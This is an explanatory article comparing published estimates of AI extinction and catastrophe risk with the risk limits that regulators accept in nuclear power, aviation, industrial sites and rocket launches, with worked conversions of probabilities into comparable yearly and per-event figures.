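# Comparing AI catastrophic risks with the risks accepted in other high-hazard industries

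## What it means to compare AI risk with accepted risk elsewhere

Industries that can kill many people at once, such as aviation, nuclear power and chemical manufacture, work under limits on the risk they may impose on workers and the public. Regulators have expressed some of those limits as numbers. Comparing AI risk with accepted risk elsewhere means comparing an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe with one of those numbers, to see whether society would allow another industry to impose the same risk.

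Specialists had made such comparisons for some years before the comparisons reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that the figure was a personal estimate.

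Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and comparisons with familiar technologies followed immediately. Axios observed that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The analogy is loose because those passengers are about to fly in the current generation and could refuse to fly in the next, whereas nobody can avoid the risk in Hubinger's case.

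Other writers objected to the probability itself, usually shortened to "p(doom)". Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. Wright (2026) made the same complaint in the title of *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*. Harford (2026) joked in *The problem with P(doom)* that people make up a number when they cannot keep all the considerations in their heads.

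At the start of October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He wanted AI laboratories to work like the aviation or nuclear industry, with redundant safeguards and careful planning, so that an inevitable human error "does not open a door to disaster", as quoted in Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. AI companies do not know how to do this, he wrote, "but other people do". OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

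### Levels of risk and safety practices

Axios and Robinson both compared AI with nuclear power. Axios compared levels of risk, asking how probable a disaster is and whether anyone would accept that probability from a reactor. Robinson compared safety practices, which are what people in a dangerous industry do every day to prevent accidents.

British nuclear regulation illustrates what copying the practices would involve. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, described them for the general public and became the source of much later thinking about risk limits. No company could start building a nuclear plant without a site licence, and inspectors granted one only when the design satisfied them. The company had to produce a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence,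 that the plant was safe enough for its purpose. Site inspectors aimed to spend at least a quarter of their time at the plant. Operators had to shut each reactor down periodically for inspection, could not restart it without consent, and had to log every unauthorised release of radioactivity, however small.

An AI company could adopt everything Robinson proposes without anybody stating a probability of catastrophe, so Gold's objection does not refute the proposal. But a laboratory could have resident inspectors and a lengthy safety case and still run a risk a thousand times higher than a nuclear regulator would allow. Finding out whether it does requires an estimate of the risk and a limit to compare it with. That comparison of risk levels is the subject here.

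### Risk, severity and thresholds

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean either the probability of a harm or its severity. HSE gives the example of a steeplechaser approaching a high fence, where someone who calls the jump risky may mean only that a fall would be very bad. Regulators use "risk" to mean the combination of probability and severity, with severity measured in deaths, injuries or money. An estimate of risk therefore has to name the event and give its severity and probability, normally over some period. Hubinger's post did all of this. Axios presented it alongside a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That remark includes a probability but no definite event or period, so it cannot be compared with any industry's limit until someone supplies both.

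A risk threshold is a stated limit on how probable a harm of a given severity may be before somebody has to act. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes it from the capability thresholds on which AI companies mainly rely. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards. Developers can test for abilities much more reliably than they can estimate probabilities of disaster, so the paper recommends that companies still make most decisions using capability thresholds. But a capability threshold doesn't specify a probability, so one cannot compare it directly with a risk limit from aviation or nuclear power.

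Regulators then ask who bears the risk. Individual risk is the probability per year that an activity kills one particular person, such as someone who lives half a mile from a chemical works. Societal risk is the probability per year that the activity kills many people in one event. Two activities can have the same individual risk but different societal risk. For example, two plants might each have 1,000 neighbours, every one of whom has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by an accident there. Accidents at the first plant kill one neighbour at a time, about once a century, while an accident at the second kills all 1,000 together once in 100,000 years, on average. Individual risk and the average number of deaths per year are the same at both plants. HSE treats societal risk as a separate problem because a single event with 1,000 deaths also brings disruption, fear and questions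 of public accountability that scattered deaths do not.

Human extinction is an odd case under these definitions because it would kill everyone. Each person's individual risk from it equals the probability that it happens, and the societal risk is as large as a societal risk can be.

### The British three-band scheme

The best-known framework for risk limits came out of the planning inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986, Sir Frank Layfield's report on the inquiry recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so in 1988, and its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework from nuclear power to workplace hazards generally. Britain's present nuclear regulator, ONR, still treats tolerability as central to its framework.

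In this scheme, an acceptable risk is one people are willing to take more or less as it is, while a tolerable risk is one they live with for the sake of some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, and keep reducing where possible. Because of the condition about control, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence matters in the 2026 dispute. It counts against calling the risk tolerable, whatever one thinks of the 10%.

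The scheme sorts risks into three bands. For individual risk of death the boundaries are as follows.

| Band | Member of the public, per year | Worker, per year | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 10,000 | above 1 in 1,000 | Rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in a million | from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million | Allows the activity if the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
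| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million | Usually asks for nothing further |

These are probabilities per person per year. Koessler and colleagues quote the two figures for the public "per plant-year", so a reader could mistake them for the chance that a plant has a fatal accident.

The lower boundary is very low. HSE puts the background risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, at about 1 in 100 per year, which is ten thousand times higher. The upper boundary is lenient, and HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite". They came from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do far better. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from domestic gas, averaged over the population of Great Britain, was about 1 in 1.5 million. For construction workers in 1999/2000 it was about 1 in 21,000, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. An analyst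 who presents 1 in 10,000 as the risk that the British public accepts is citing the most that the regulator would tolerate. HSE also describes its figures as guidelines to be applied with common sense, which users have not always done. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise the way industry uses them.

Hubinger's estimate is far above even the lenient figure. A 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly, is roughly 1 in 100 per year for every person alive. That is a hundred times the limit for members of the public, ten times the limit for workers, and about as large as the background risk of death from everything else. The estimate would have to fall to about 0.1% per decade to meet the limit for the public, so the risk would still be unacceptable if Hubinger were ten times too pessimistic. But the comparison is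 only as good as the estimate, so it is no use to anyone who agrees with Gold that the estimate has no basis.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In the middle band, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. British courts have long weighted this test towards safety, so the operator must pay for a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

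Suppose a plant exposes each of 500 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000, which is inside the tolerable band, and a new containment system would halve that risk. The system would prevent an average of 0.0125 deaths per year, or half a death over 40 years. If the operator values a prevented death at £2 million, it should buy the system at any price up to £1 million under an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, it must still buy the system at somewhat more than £1 million, and may refuse only if the price is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE does not set a single multiplier. It expects proportionately more spending near the top of the band than near the bottom, where it may not be worth spending anything.

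Being under the upper limit is therefore never enough by itself. The legal duty still applies in the lowest band, although the regulator normally stops pressing for further action there. Under the British scheme, an AI developer that showed its risk was below 1 in 10,000 per year could then begin to argue about which further precautions are worth their cost.

### How to read an F-N curve

The two plants with 1,000 neighbours have the same individual risk, so regulators distinguish them with a graph called an F-N curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The point at 100 deaths counts accidents that kill exactly 100 people and all larger ones, so the curve never rises from left to right.

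A hypothetical chemical works has three possible accidents. On average, a fire that kills 2 people happens once in 1,000 years, an explosion that kills 20 once in 10,000 years, and a toxic cloud that kills 200 once in 100,000 years. The plant's F-N curve steps down at 2, 20 and 200 deaths.

| Deaths, N | Accidents that kill at least N | Frequency, F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | fire, explosion, cloud | 0.00111 per year (about 1 in 900) |
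| 3 to 20 | explosion, cloud | 0.00011 per year (about 1 in 9,100) |
| 21 to 200 | cloud | 0.00001 per year (1 in 100,000) |
| more than 200 | none | 0 |

A limit on societal risk is a point or a line on the same graph, and a site fails if its curve passes above that limit. HSE proposes one such point for a major industrial site: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. The works in the example has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 for such accidents, so it passes by a factor of twenty. If the toxic cloud were expected once in 2,000 years, the works would fail. It would fail even if it had 10,000 neighbours and the wind determined which 200 of them died, although each neighbour's individual risk would then be only about 1 in 100,000 per year, well within the tolerable range.

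HSE's point comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk, after improvements, ministers judged to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Applying it to AI would be a larger extrapolation. The axis would have to run from 50 deaths to eight billion, and a single point does not determine how steeply the permitted frequency should fall over that range.

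### Where thresholds come from

The Canvey Island decision was a political judgement about one place. Koessler and colleagues reviewed risk limits in several industries and found three main ways to set them. A regulator can look at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, as the engineer Chauncey Starr did in 1969. It can look at what other industries do, as American nuclear regulators did when they compared nuclear power with coal. Or it can use a cost-benefit analysis to weigh the harm an activity may cause against its benefits and the cost of making it safer.

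Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from others. That may be why so many of them use the same figure of 1 in a million per year for individual risk, and it is a reason not to count their agreement as independent support for the figure. Limits on societal risk vary much more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found acceptable frequencies ranging from 1 in a million per year for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An analyst who switches from one of these limits to the other changes the result of the comparison by a factor of 100,000, even with the same estimate of AI risk. Cost-benefit analysis would avoid copying limits from elsewhere, and Koessler and colleagues think that AI may need it because no other industry offers comparable benefits.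 Few regulators have attempted it systematically, and the main exception they give is the maritime industry.

Comparing risk levels therefore takes several steps, and their order matters. The analyst first states the AI risk in the units that industries use, reads the industry figures correctly, and chooses which industry to compare with. The analyst then scales that industry's risk limit to far larger numbers of deaths and accounts for benefits and consent. Finally, the analyst checks whether the probabilities for AI and for the industry rest on comparable evidence before using the result to decide what AI developers may do.

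## Putting the AI risk into comparable units

Many published estimates of AI risk leave the event or the period vague, so an analyst has to define both before comparing an estimate with an industrial limit. The analyst also has to decide whose activity the estimate covers, and whether it covers the total risk of the event or only the risk that AI adds.

### The event and the period

People use "AI catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Human extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as an incident with 50 deaths, and a pandemic that killed millions would fall in between. A permanent loss of control, in which AI systems take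 over but leave people alive, is harder to place on this scale. Industrial limits are based on deaths, so a takeover that killed nobody would not appear on an F-N curve, however bad it was. Many estimates combine it with extinction anyway. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asks what outcomes could possibly be similarly bad.

One person's estimate can more than double depending on which event it covers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of somebody building powerful AI, and a 22% chance of an AI takeover, according to the FAQ page *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 46%, but that is his guess at the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future, a much wider event that most people may survive. Of these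 three figures, only the 20% is comparable to a limit on deaths.

The periods vary just as much. Hubinger gave a decade, other forecasters use 2100 or the next hundred years, and many of the experts in that list give no date. Christiano's ten years start when powerful AI arrives, so converting them to calendar dates requires a forecast of when that will happen. Some estimates are also conditional. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Someone who accepts the 10% but sees only an even chance of such AI within ten years would put the risk for the decade at no more than about 5%.

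### Whose risk, and compared with what

Hubinger's estimate covers AI from every developer, while a risk limit for a nuclear plant covers one site. An analyst who compares the two directly holds a whole industry to the standard for a single installation. To compare them fairly, the analyst would have to add up the nuclear risk from all plants or work out one AI company's share of the AI risk.

The next choice is between total, marginal and residual risk. Suppose that without AI the chance of an engineered pandemic is 1 in 1,000 per year, and that a new AI model with no safeguards would raise it to 1.5 in 1,000. The total risk is then 1.5 in 1,000, and the marginal risk, the part the model adds, is 0.5 in 1,000. If the developer screens customers and blocks dangerous requests, and these safeguards remove four fifths of the added risk, the residual total is 1.1 in 1,000, of which the model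 accounts for 0.1. The developer and its critics could therefore quote correct figures that differ by a factor of eleven for the same model with the same safeguards.

Nuclear limits are closest to the smallest of these figures, because they apply to the risk a plant adds to a neighbour's life with its safety systems in place. But the baseline for that added risk is having no plant. If an AI developer includes its rivals' models in the baseline, it can find that its own model adds almost nothing, even if the industry as a whole adds a great deal.

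### Surveys, tournaments and executives

In the best-known survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. The median probability of extinction or something comparable was between 5% and 10%, depending on the wording. One version asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and set no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that its median answer was 5% and its mean 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very large probabilities. Analysts who cite 5% and analysts who cite 16% may therefore be using the same answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

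A survey measures what its respondents believe, so the result depends on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the organisers had also changed the question slightly.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", who knew less about AI but had a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects. The experts put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.4%. The superforecasters' record is evidence of skill, but it comes from questions about fairly ordinary events that resolved within a few years.

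Executives' statements are the least precise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes two executives. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has described superintelligence as probably the biggest threat to humanity's survival, but gave no number. Neither specifies a time period. Their statements are weak evidence of the size of the risk, but much better evidence that the people running these companies believe it is substantial.

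### Models that multiply steps

A scenario model breaks a catastrophe into steps, estimates the probability of each and multiplies the probabilities. Nuclear engineers developed the technique. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke severe reactor accidents into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is harder for AI because the method assumes that engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, and nobody can do so for a general-purpose model working in an open-ended environment.

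Joe Carlsmith applied the idea to an existential catastrophe from AI, multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps, and arrived at more than 10%. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, reviewers who used the same steps got different answers. Such differences are expected when each step is a judgement, but the reviewers could see which step they disagreed about.

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but argues that the average is misleading when the inputs are very uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 5% or 95%. The average for each step is 50%, so the average for the catastrophe is 25%. But there is a three-in-four chance that at least one step has the low value, which puts the risk below 5%. Otherwise the risk is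 about 90%. The 25% average is still the correct figure for calculating expected deaths, but the true risk is probably much lower.

Cybercrime, unlike extinction, has a record of past attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. An attempt succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so small improvements across the stages compound. An attack with ten stages, each with an 80% chance of success, works about 11% of the time. If AI raised the chance at every stage to 90%, the attack would work about 35% of the time.

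The best AI systems of 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine risk models and lowered it in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to how they obtained their estimates. Nine human experts provided the estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small firms, and a language model simulating five experts provided them for the rest. Where both made estimates, the humans predicted far larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large.

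### One cyber model worked through

Anterola and colleagues used the same structure in July 2026 to estimate the harm from giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released that April. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion per year without AI (plausible range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and divided that total among ten types of attack.

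Ransomware against large organisations illustrates the calculation. In the baseline, criminals make 50,000 attempts per year, half succeed and each success costs $4 million, totalling $100 billion. The paper assumes that AI adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000. It gives these a 60% chance of success because Mythos Preview completed six out of ten test runs of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion per year. Repeating this for the other types gives the following totals.

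| Type of attack | Harm without AI, $ billion per year | Harm added by AI, $ billion per year |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | 120 | 26.4 |
| Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | 140 | 23.25 |
| Ransomware and data theft against large organisations | 150 | 18.0 |
| Attacks on hardened organisations and software suppliers | 60 | 0.24 |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or whole countries | 30 | 0.01 |
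| Total | 500 | 67.9 |

The $67.9 billion is the marginal risk when the public has access to the model. The paper multiplies this figure by a factor for each release method. Publishing the model's weights, so that anybody could copy and modify it, would double the added harm to $135.8 billion. Restricting access to vetted customers would reduce it to $0.32 billion.

Anterola and colleagues describe these inputs as illustrative, and some of them strongly affect the result. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion. They leave out AI's help to defenders, which might offset much of the phishing and fraud. They apply the 60% success rate only to the extra ransomware attempts. If existing gangs also adopted the model and succeeded as often, the 60% rate would apply to all 55,000 attempts, and the added harm from ransomware would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

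A more basic problem is that the result is hard to compare with a limit on catastrophes. Nearly three quarters of the added harm comes from the first two rows, which cover huge numbers of small crimes. The attacks most likely to kill people contribute almost nothing, because the paper assumes that AI gives little help with them. Anterola and colleagues therefore warn against reading $67.9 billion per year as 68 times SB 53's $1 billion threshold, which applies to a single incident. An F-N curve plots the frequency of events above each size, which an average yearly loss doesn't provide. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their models and say that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

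The risk from biological weapons is most naturally measured in deaths. Anterola and colleagues set out the steps from choosing an agent to releasing it, but found too little evidence to calculate a result. They point out that it is easy to understate the risk by modelling only one way of obtaining a pathogen, when an attacker may have several and needs only one to work.

### People who reject the number or decline to give one

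Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, describes how his team at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could deliberately kill everyone. They began with the hypothesis that humans are too numerous, adaptable and dispersed for this to happen. They concluded that exploding all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But they thought a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality, so they judged extinction possible, though very hard to bring about.

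This result affects one step of a scenario model, the chance that an attempt at extinction succeeds. It doesn't estimate the probability that AI makes the attempt. It also doesn't help much with an industrial comparison, because HSE's criterion for industrial sites covers accidents that kill 50 or more people, and a disaster that spared 800,000 people would still kill over eight billion.

Benthall thinks the question is badly posed. He defines risk as the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of what is exposed. In the usual scenarios, the direct hazard is an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon, and AI is only one way of bringing it about. If such a virus is feasible, somebody may eventually make it without AI, in which case AI only makes it happen sooner.

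This is an argument for calculating marginal risk, which may still be large. Suppose that without AI, an engineered virus would pose a 0.1% risk of extinction per year from 2050 onwards, and that AI brings the starting date forward to 2030. The twenty extra years add a risk of about 2%. Benthall also recognises that AI might do something humans could never have done, or might itself dominate humans. In those cases there is no later date to compare with.

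Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts a different step, that AI could improve itself indefinitely. He accepts that AI systems have improved parts of their own machinery, but compares indefinite self-improvement with the attempt to create life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of the components but still can't get them to sustain one another. He calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. An analyst could represent this view as a low probability of self-sustaining improvement, but Klainerman doesn't give a figure.

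In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he is too uncertain to argue for any particular position, and that people who had studied the subject already had answers to his earlier objections. He nevertheless joined the scientific panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

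Tsimerman's calculation depends on how much the work would reduce the risk, so it can be done without knowing the total. The 0.1% has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the expected saving would be about 820,000 lives. Comparing AI with an industrial limit does require the total risk, so Gowers could support the institute without knowing whether AI exceeds the limit.

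### Converting to a yearly or hourly probability

Let *P* be the probability of the event over *T* years, and assume that the yearly probability *p* stays the same throughout. The chance of getting through all *T* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *T* times, and this must equal 1 − *P*. Therefore

*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

For a 10% risk over ten years, *p* is 1 − 0.9^0.1, or about 1.05% per year. Ten years contain about 87,660 hours, so the same method gives about 1.2 in a million per hour. A 0.1% risk over ten years equals about 0.01% per year, or about 1.1 in 100 million per hour.

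Dividing a multi-year risk by the number of years approximates the annual risk well when the probability is small, but not when it is large. For a 95% risk over ten years, division gives 9.5% per year, but the correct figure is about 26%.

The table applies the formula to several estimates. One is 30% within five years, which Gowers says some circles don't consider extreme. Another is the mean answer to a version of the 2023 survey question that asked about the next 100 years.

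| Estimate | Per year | Per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in 5 years | 1 in 15 | 8,100 |
| 10% in 10 years (Hubinger's minimum) | 1 in 95 | 1,200 |
| 14.4% in 100 years (2023 survey, mean) | 1 in 640 | 180 |
| 3% by 2100 (tournament, AI experts) | 1 in 2,600 | 45 |
| 0.1% in 10 years | 1 in 10,000 | 11 |
| 0.4% by 2100 (tournament, superforecasters) | 1 in 19,500 | 6 |

The survey's 14.4% is higher than Hubinger's 10%, but as a yearly rate it is only about a seventh as large. In the tournament, the AI experts' estimate is about four times the British limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public, and the superforecasters' is about half the limit. So at the low end of the estimates, whether AI risk exceeds what a nuclear regulator would tolerate depends on which group of forecasters one believes.

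Hourly figures are useful mainly because aviation sets limits per flight-hour. But an aircraft endangers its passengers only during the flight, whereas the conversion above counts every hour of the day.

### When a yearly rate is misleading

A constant yearly rate suits a nuclear plant, which does much the same thing every year. The main AI scenarios involve a one-time transition, when AI systems become far more capable than people. If Hubinger's 10% all falls within a two-year transition at the end of the decade, the risk is close to zero for eight years and about 5% in each of the last two. Eight years without a catastrophe would then be no evidence that the next two will be safe.

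Nobody knows when the transition will come, so an estimate of a person's risk of dying next year can reasonably spread the probability over the decade. But a company about to train the system that starts the transition knows the date. If the 10% is the chance that the transition goes wrong, the company's decision carries a 10% risk, and quoting 1.05% per year would understate it almost tenfold.

Annualising can also make a one-off risk look almost as small as you like. If the same transition might happen at any time in the next hundred years, the formula gives about 0.1% per year, a tenth of the ten-year figure, although the transition is no safer.

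One solution is to state the risk per event. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, does this because a rocket endangers the public only when it flies. The current regulation, eCFR's *Safety criteria*, limits the risk of death or serious injury to any member of the public to 1 in a million for each launch. An AI developer could likewise state the risk of training or releasing a particular model.

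### Splitting a risk into acceptable parts

The FAA also limits the expected number of casualties among the public as a whole. Until 2016 it applied this limit separately to three hazards: falling debris, toxic gases and the blast wave from an explosion. The limit for each was 30 expected casualties per million launches. A launch with 29 from each hazard therefore passed with a total of 87, while a much safer launch with 31 from debris and none from the others failed.

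SpaceX wanted to fly the first stage of a Falcon 9 rocket back to Cape Canaveral. The expected casualties were 86 per million launches, almost all from debris. The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* records that this total was within the US Air Force's existing limit of 100 for the three hazards together. The launch still needed a waiver because it exceeded the FAA's limit for debris.

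The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 per million launches, so operators could no longer gain by spreading risk among the hazards. How much total risk to allow was a separate decision, and the FAA set the new limit above the sum of the old ones, which was 90 per million. It also let operators round their results to one significant figure, so a launch with 149 per million passes. The FAA was following the Air Force, which had relaxed its own limit after more than 5,000 launches under the old one.

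The same rule also replaced a combined limit for launch and re-entry with separate limits of 1 in 10,000 each, so an orbital mission that includes both can now impose twice that risk. ACTA, a consulting firm, pointed out that neither limit would cover a spacecraft that breaks down in orbit and later falls to Earth out of control. The FAA agreed, and replied that the law only allows it to license deliberate re-entries.

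AI offers more ways to divide a risk. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per year and applies the limit separately to four companies and, within each company, to five scenarios. If the risk in each of the twenty assessments is 0.5 in 10,000 per year, all of them pass. But if the scenarios don't overlap, the total risk is 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the limit. Separate limits are less of a problem in the nuclear industry because most people live near one plant at most, whereas everybody is exposed to an extinction risk from every AI company.

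Adding the scenarios' risks together can overstate the total if the scenarios overlap. For example, a stolen password may be the first stage of a ransomware attack, so a model that lists password theft and ransomware separately may count some of the harm twice.

The EU's AI Act requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable for systems it classes as high-risk, as Koessler and colleagues note. The provider therefore has to add up the hazards of its own system, but the provision does not require anyone to add up the risks from different providers.

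## Reading the accepted-risk figures of aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators also split a total risk into parts, and their best-known figure, one in a billion per flight hour, limits only one part. It is the highest average probability that their guidance allows for a single kind of catastrophic failure on a single type of aircraft, though it is easy to mistake for the accepted chance of a plane crash. Nuclear power's best-known figure, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, can be misread in a different way, because it limits the chance of damage to a reactor's fuel and does not directly limit deaths.

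### What "one in a billion" covers

The current American guidance is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for manufacturers of large aircraft that replaced a version from 1988. The manufacturer first lists the aircraft's failure conditions, which are the effects that one or more failures or errors have on the aircraft or the people in it, such as the loss of all control over the rudder. More severe conditions have to be rarer.

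| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

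An accident with two deaths is therefore catastrophic in aviation, although it would fall far short of the threshold in California's SB 53.

The manufacturer calculates the average probability by predicting how many times the condition will occur over the working lives of all aircraft of that type, then dividing by the total hours they will fly. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours before it retires. Together they will fly 60 million hours, so a condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 6% chance of ever occurring on any of them. This fits the regulation's requirement that catastrophic failure conditions be "extremely improbable", which the FAA takes to mean that nobody expects them to occur in the entire life of the type.

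### How regulators derived it

The figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were writing safety standards for Concorde. The FAA sets out their three-step reasoning in an appendix to its circular.

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from faults in the design of aircraft systems, or one per 10 million flight hours.
3. An aircraft has at most about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic. If they share the one in 10 million equally, each may occur once per billion flight hours.

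In symbols, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The first two steps are estimates of how safe flying already was. They became a limit because, according to the older European guidance *AMJ 25.1309*, it seemed reasonable that new designs should be no less safe. The limit is therefore based on a level of risk that people already accepted.

The third step, which gives each failure condition a fixed share of the total, is a convenience. Checking an aircraft against the total of one in 10 million required analysing all its systems together, which the British regulators found impractical. With fixed shares, engineers could check the conditions one at a time. According to the European guidance, the number 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as intended. According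 to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator EASA plans to apply the same limit of one in a billion to some electric air taxis, although the 100 was a guess about large aircraft.

The third step would be a bigger problem for an AI regulator that copied the figure. A limit of one in a billion per failure condition caps the total risk only if somebody can list the failure conditions, and nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose AI model.

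### Taking one part for the whole aircraft

If all 100 conditions were at their limit, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would be expected to have six catastrophic failures during its life, even though any one condition would probably never occur. Reading one in a billion as the limit for all of an aircraft's systems together therefore understates the accepted risk by a factor of about 100.

Koessler and colleagues give one in a billion per flight hour as the American ceiling for "failure conditions" that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. This is a fair account of the 1988 circular they cite, but readers will interpret the plural correctly only if they already know that the limit applies to each condition separately, not to all of them combined.

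Even the total of one in 10 million leaves out most causes of accidents. It doesn't cover sabotage or failures of the aircraft's main structure, and other rules deal with engine parts that burst out of their casing. The FAA also considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of mistakes by pilots and mechanics. The manufacturer may assume that the crew responds correctly to a warning if it is easy to recognise and the response does not overload them. For these reasons, the FAA warns that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

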